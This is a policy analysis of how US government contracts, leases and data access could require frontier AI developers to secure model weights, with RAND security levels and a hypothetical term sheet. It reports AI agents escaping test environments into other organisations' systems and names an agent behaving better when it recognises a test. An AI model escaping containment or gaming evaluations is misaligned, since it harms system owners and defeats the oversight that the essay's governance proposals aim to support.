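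The argument is also stronger for testing than for protecting weights. A developer can let officials test a model for 30 days fairly cheaply and then use the result to attract other customers. Securing its research computers against a foreign intelligence service would cost far more, and few commercial buyers would notice the difference.

### The August talks

Large technology companies suggested safety measures to the White House in the summer of 2026, partly to keep receiving federal contracts. Tucker (2026) reported the talks in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, published by Defense One on 5 August, and described the measures as secret. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and research tools.

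If federal contracts were a large part of the companies' motive for offering safety measures, the talks suggest that contracts give the government more influence than their share of revenue implies. But the companies had also just watched the Commerce Department take two of Anthropic's models offline, and may have made the offer mainly to avoid the same treatment. The talks alone don't show how much each motive mattered.

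Five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask what standards it used when it restricted a model, which laws it relied on and how a company could appeal. They called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". The executive order set a 1 August deadline for the new testing system, but the administration had not publicly confirmed a system by then.

### The case against governing by contract

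Tillipman believes the government can impose rules on AI developers through procurement, but she has long criticised governing them this way. She describes procurement as a private channel between the government and one supplier at a time, and says it does little to limit the government's own use of AI.

Tillipman's first concern is secrecy. The tests and threshold that decide whether a model is "covered" are classified. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June that officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the order into effect. Tillipman accepts that the government must keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But she wants CAISI to publish the standard, with the intelligence on threats in a confidential annex, and to accredit outside testers.

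Agencies can write contract terms in public rather than in secret, though, as GSA did with its AI clause. Companies took part in that process far more than the public did, but anyone could read the result.

The second problem is that each agreement binds only the company that makes it. Anthropic's commitments on Fable 5 don't bind OpenAI or Google, so a developer that agrees to expensive security may have to compete with one that hasn't. A standard contract clause reduces this problem among companies that sell to the government, but it doesn't bind developers that don't. Anthropic's customers also had no say in the terms of its agreement, although they had lost the service for almost three weeks.

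Contract terms are also easy to reverse, as the suspension of CMMC's outside assessments showed. A new administration could just as quickly drop a clause on model weights, or offer to waive it for a developer that accepted some unrelated demand. Such an offer is a particular worry because the government has already used a supply-chain security law to punish Anthropic for refusing terms on permitted uses.

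Defenders of procurement can reply that no federal law on frontier AI security exists to replace it. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft bill in June that would require larger developers to report on their models and accept independent checks. While Congress debates such bills, agencies can write contract terms and correct bad requirements without waiting for a new statute. This is a good argument for using contracts in the meantime, especially to protect information the government hands over, but a weaker one for relying on them to protect model weights, because a developer that finds the terms too expensive can still decline the work.

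## What would a security contract with an AI developer have to contain?

In January 2025, Los Alamos announced a partnership with OpenAI to install the company's newest reasoning models on Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), Venado would then move to a classified network shared by researchers from all three weapons laboratories. Triad, the laboratory's operator, has to guard the models on that network under the security clauses in its contract, but the contract has no effect on the copies that OpenAI keeps on its own systems.

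### One copy or the whole company?

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out that developers can supply agencies through government-approved clouds without applying the same controls to their own development systems.

Which systems a security condition must cover depends on what the government wants to protect. If the government wants to protect only its own documents, the condition can be limited to the systems that hold them, which is roughly GSA's approach. To guard against tampering with a model before delivery, the condition must cover the systems the developer uses to train and update the model. To keep a foreign government from getting the model, it must cover every copy the company has, including copies on rented computers.

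The contract also has to cover models that the developer has never sold. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect developers to increasingly earn more from using their best models internally to automate AI research than from selling access to them. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from the leading developers.

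The draft also shows how strict security would slow the company's work. It would put the company's research on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in "enclaves" inside that network that run only approved code, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. An ordinary 10-gigabit link can carry two terabytes, a plausible size for a large model, in under half an hour. If the hardware allowed only 10 megabits a second, stealing the same amount of data would take more than 18 days, which gives the company time to notice. But the limit would also slow legitimate transfers and, according to the draft, might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

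Suppose an invented developer, Quillmere, has revenue of $8 billion a year, including $80 million from federal agencies. Securing a separate government copy of its model weights would cost $10 million a year, and securing the weights everywhere would cost $300 million. Quillmere would probably accept a contract that required it to secure only the government copy. It would probably refuse one that required it to secure the weights everywhere, unless the government paid much more or offered something else of value.

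The government could reduce the cost by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, wherever the company keeps them. The task force's draft does this, but lets each company decide which models qualify. A contract would need to define those models in a way the developer can't change on its own.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of how well a developer should guard its weights use a five-level scale from RAND (2024), with each level defined by the attacker it should stop. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. The study identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

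| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
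| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them needs little else to use the model. It estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), while training a new one cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize.

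A contract that required only "SL4" would be hard to enforce, because the levels describe a result. An agency could stage something like an SL3 attack by hiring ten good testers for a few months, but it could not realistically stage an SL5 attack. For the higher levels, the contract would need to list specific controls and require tests of the parts that testers can reach.

### Standards built on the levels

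The task force's draft is the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into such a list. It is an "overlay", a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the main catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems. Its physical rules are partly based on the government's specifications for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and designing chips.

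Putting the whole draft into a contract would be premature. Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections and that private vetting of staff may not be good enough. The draft also lets the company's own chief security officer approve its facilities, so an agency would have to give that job to an outside official.

The government has published less. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from NIST and CAISI, analyses threats to data centres and suggests basic remedies. Guo and Tomlinson describe it as groundwork for later guidelines. The draft doesn't cover buildings, staff or supply chains, and companies don't have to follow it. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley, suggests that the draft may eventually influence federal purchasing requirements. The agenda for a July workshop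 at NIST (2026) listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for a data centre standard.

An agency that can't wait could adapt an existing standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from a proven baseline and adding controls for AI. It warns that monitoring tools designed for offices may not cope with the amount of data moving through an AI data centre. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has already published requirements for AI computing platforms. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, these include a ban on remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine.

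None of this fully protects the research methods behind the models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such methods and proposes a separate five-level scale for them. Some methods are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation, so securing the weights doesn't protect them.

Developers claim much less than SL5. Anthropic has said its "ASL-3" standard should stop most attackers from stealing weights, but it did not design the standard to stop the most capable states. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, with the top of that range reserved for models that could largely automate AI research. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at about SL3.

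These are the companies' own claims or outsiders' estimates, and no recognised certificate exists to confirm them. The same commentary describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. They apparently used the model without taking its weights, a risk the 2024 scale does not cover.

### What the models themselves do

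In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got out of the environments meant to contain them and into other organisations' computers. A contract that covered only theft would not have applied, because nobody had taken the developers' weights.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself elsewhere as an insider threat. They think that defences against spies would also help against such a model, and a network with no outside connection would indeed block traffic in both directions. But the draft has no measures specifically for misbehaving models. Customers also want agents that can use the internet, so the developer can't isolate every system.

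A contract could instead require the developer to specify which outside systems an agent may reach, record what it does, and maintain a shutdown method the agent can't disable. The developer would also have to warn the owner of any system an agent entered without permission.

### Evidence, reports and repairs

*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a paper for CSET, examined what agencies had learned from putting cybersecurity rules into contracts. It cites a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers in which 70 percent claimed to comply based on a self-assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements. Mitch and colleagues describe a similar experience in health care, where organisations had mostly assessed themselves and the government found widespread failures once it began auditing them.

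A developer's own account is therefore not enough for its most capable models, but outside checks have their own risks, because an assessor with full access to the weights could steal them. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends setting standard levels of access and giving assessors no more access than they need. For example, an assessor could test the developer's defenses without touching the weights by trying to smuggle out a worthless marked file of the same size as the model.

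Schoemaker thought outside auditing could work well for AI because an auditor would examine a single product, as with cloud services, rather than the whole company. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect an agency's data, but protecting the weights requires auditing much of the company.

Mitch and colleagues suggest that developers report serious incidents within 72 hours. In a contract covering model weights, that period should begin when an employee or an automatic alarm first detects a possible theft, and the duty to report should apply whether or not the government uses the model. The same duty could cover incidents in which an AI agent enters an outside system.

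The study gives example repair deadlines of 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones, with monthly progress meetings. Thirty days is a long time to leave a model exposed, so the contract should also require temporary protection, such as moving the weights off the affected computers.

### Two sets of advice, and what happened next

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to improve developers' security.

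| Approach | Who has to comply | Main sanctions | Study's rating of the security achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | Every developer of high-risk models | Fines, suspended operations, publicity | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models agencies use | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Loss of certificate, publicity | Medium to low |
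| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low |

The study suggests that government-led rules may be justified if policymakers think AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter approaches may be enough if they are less worried. It does not recommend one over the other.

The sanctions differ greatly. In the study's example of legal standards, fines for a critical failure start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day. If Quillmere left a failure uncorrected for 30 more days, it would owe $160 million, which is also the suggested cap of 2 percent of its revenue. If its only penalty were losing its federal authorisation, it would lose at most $80 million a year in sales and could leave the failure uncorrected.

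The study's ratings don't entirely match its details. It says legal standards would set the highest bar, but its example of such standards aims for SL3 and SL4, while its plan for federal authorisation requires the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. Federal authorisation is presumably rated lower because fewer developers would accept that level voluntarily.

The government has not adopted the authorisation plan. The plan would have extended an OMB memorandum on software security, which OMB withdrew in January 2026. Mitch and colleagues also treated the Pentagon's move to outside assessments as a lesson learned, but the Pentagon suspended those assessments less than a year later. The government has mostly followed the fourth approach, through voluntary testing and the White House accord, and has added contract terms that protect its own data.

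Schoemaker, an Air Force major, made five recommendations:

- sort AI systems by risk
- audit only the riskier ones
- train purchasing staff before the rules take effect
- use outside auditors but leave the final decision to the government
- require incident reports by contract

The last has fared best, since GSA's AI clause now has a 72-hour deadline. Schoemaker thought OMB's two categories of risky AI were too few, but OMB merged them into one in April 2025. His warning about cost proved accurate. He cited official estimates of about $37,000 a year for an outside assessment and certification, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. The Pentagon later gave cost as a main reason for suspending the outside assessments.

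### What public resources could buy

The government can offer a developer scientific data as well as money. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes decades of scientific records at the national laboratories and simulations that few others can run. Developers are short of good training data, so they may value this material more than another small contract. Congress also gave the Energy Department $150 million in 2025 to work with industry on AI models for science.

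CSIS warns that such partnerships could let spies steal valuable data from a poorly protected partner without breaking into a laboratory. It also warns that an attack on a company's models could look like an attack on nuclear systems if the two share computers. It recommends strict vetting before partners get access to shared data and keeping the most sensitive information at the laboratories.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, greatly expanded this work. The order told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, data and AI models into one research platform. The next month the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The order also calls for common cybersecurity standards for outside partners that use the platform. Those standards concern what the government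 shares, so they would not necessarily protect a partner's own model weights. The department could make protecting those weights a condition of access, at least for the most valuable data.

Federal land may be worth even more to developers, because they need large sites with plenty of electricity. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease land for AI data centres. Companies would have had to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security that covered the model weights they developed, used or stored there. They would also have had to work with the government's AI testing centre to assess the models' national security risks.

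Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before any developer had signed a lease under it. The order that replaced it speeds up permits and also offers federal land, but drops the conditions on model weights and testing. It mentions security for leases on military bases, mainly to protect the base. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for new technical standards for high-security data centres, but a year later NIST had got no further than the draft by Guo and Tomlinson.

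An agency could still write a security condition into a lease, and some leases may contain one. The best time to do so is before construction, because thick walls, shielding and separate networks are far cheaper to build in than to add later, and the task force warns that companies can't retrofit them at short notice. But if the condition covers only the leased site, the developer could avoid it by training its most valuable models somewhere else.

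### A term sheet for Quillmere

Suppose Quillmere wants a 20-year lease on Energy Department land for a large data centre, and access to the department's scientific data. In return, the department asks it to protect its most capable models throughout the company. A "covered model" is one that Quillmere trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the top threshold in the RAND study's example, or one that CAISI judges equally capable.

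| Requirement | Evidence | Checker | Consequence | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every covered model and every copy, including unsold models and rented computers | A register, compared with computing bills | CAISI | No new data or computing time until the list is complete | Quillmere shrinks a model below the threshold, and CAISI is slow to test it |
| Meet a fixed list of SL3 controls now and SL4 controls within two years | Ten testers with a researcher's access try to remove a marked file | Government testers | A $100 million charge for each quarter in which it fails | A foreign agency uses methods the testers don't have |
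| Build the new site to the physical standard for SL5 | Inspections before the walls are closed | The Energy Department | No permission to switch on the computers | Quillmere keeps its best models in older buildings |
| Let two vetted people, acting together, approve any transfer of weights | Access records and surprise checks | The Energy Department's security office | Transfers stop until the fault is fixed | The two people work together to steal the weights |
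| Keep agents out of systems they have no permission to enter | Activity records and tests with decoy systems | CAISI | That kind of run stops until a retest | An agent recognises the test and behaves better than usual |
| Report a suspected theft or escape within 24 hours of the first alarm | Alarm records, compared with reports | An assessor the government chooses | A late report counts as a failed quarter | Staff dismiss the alarm as a false one |
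| Repair critical faults in 30 days and others in 90, with temporary protection at once | A repeat of the test that found the fault | The same assessor | Loss of data access, then of the lease | Officials keep granting extensions because they need the model |

The quarterly charge has to be high because good security would cost Quillmere $300 million a year. At $10 million a quarter, the company could save money by failing every test, but at $100 million, failing all year would cost more than complying. The lawyers would have to present the charge as a higher price for a riskier tenant, because American courts can refuse to enforce contract terms meant to punish.

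Quillmere would sign only if the land, data and federal sales together were worth more to it than the security would cost. A site might well be worth that much if it let Quillmere open a large data centre a year earlier, but it would not be if its power supply were no better than that of private land.

The department would find it hard to carry out the threat to end the lease. By then Quillmere would have spent billions of dollars on the building, and its lenders would probably have insisted on a chance to fix any breach before the lease could be ended. Agencies might also be using models that run there. The smaller consequences therefore matter more, and officials would have to apply them even when no theft had occurred.

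Quillmere would still have its weights after the lease ended, so the contract should keep the rules on covered models in force for several years afterwards. Quillmere could post a bond at the start, so that the department could collect the quarterly charge from it even after the company left the site.
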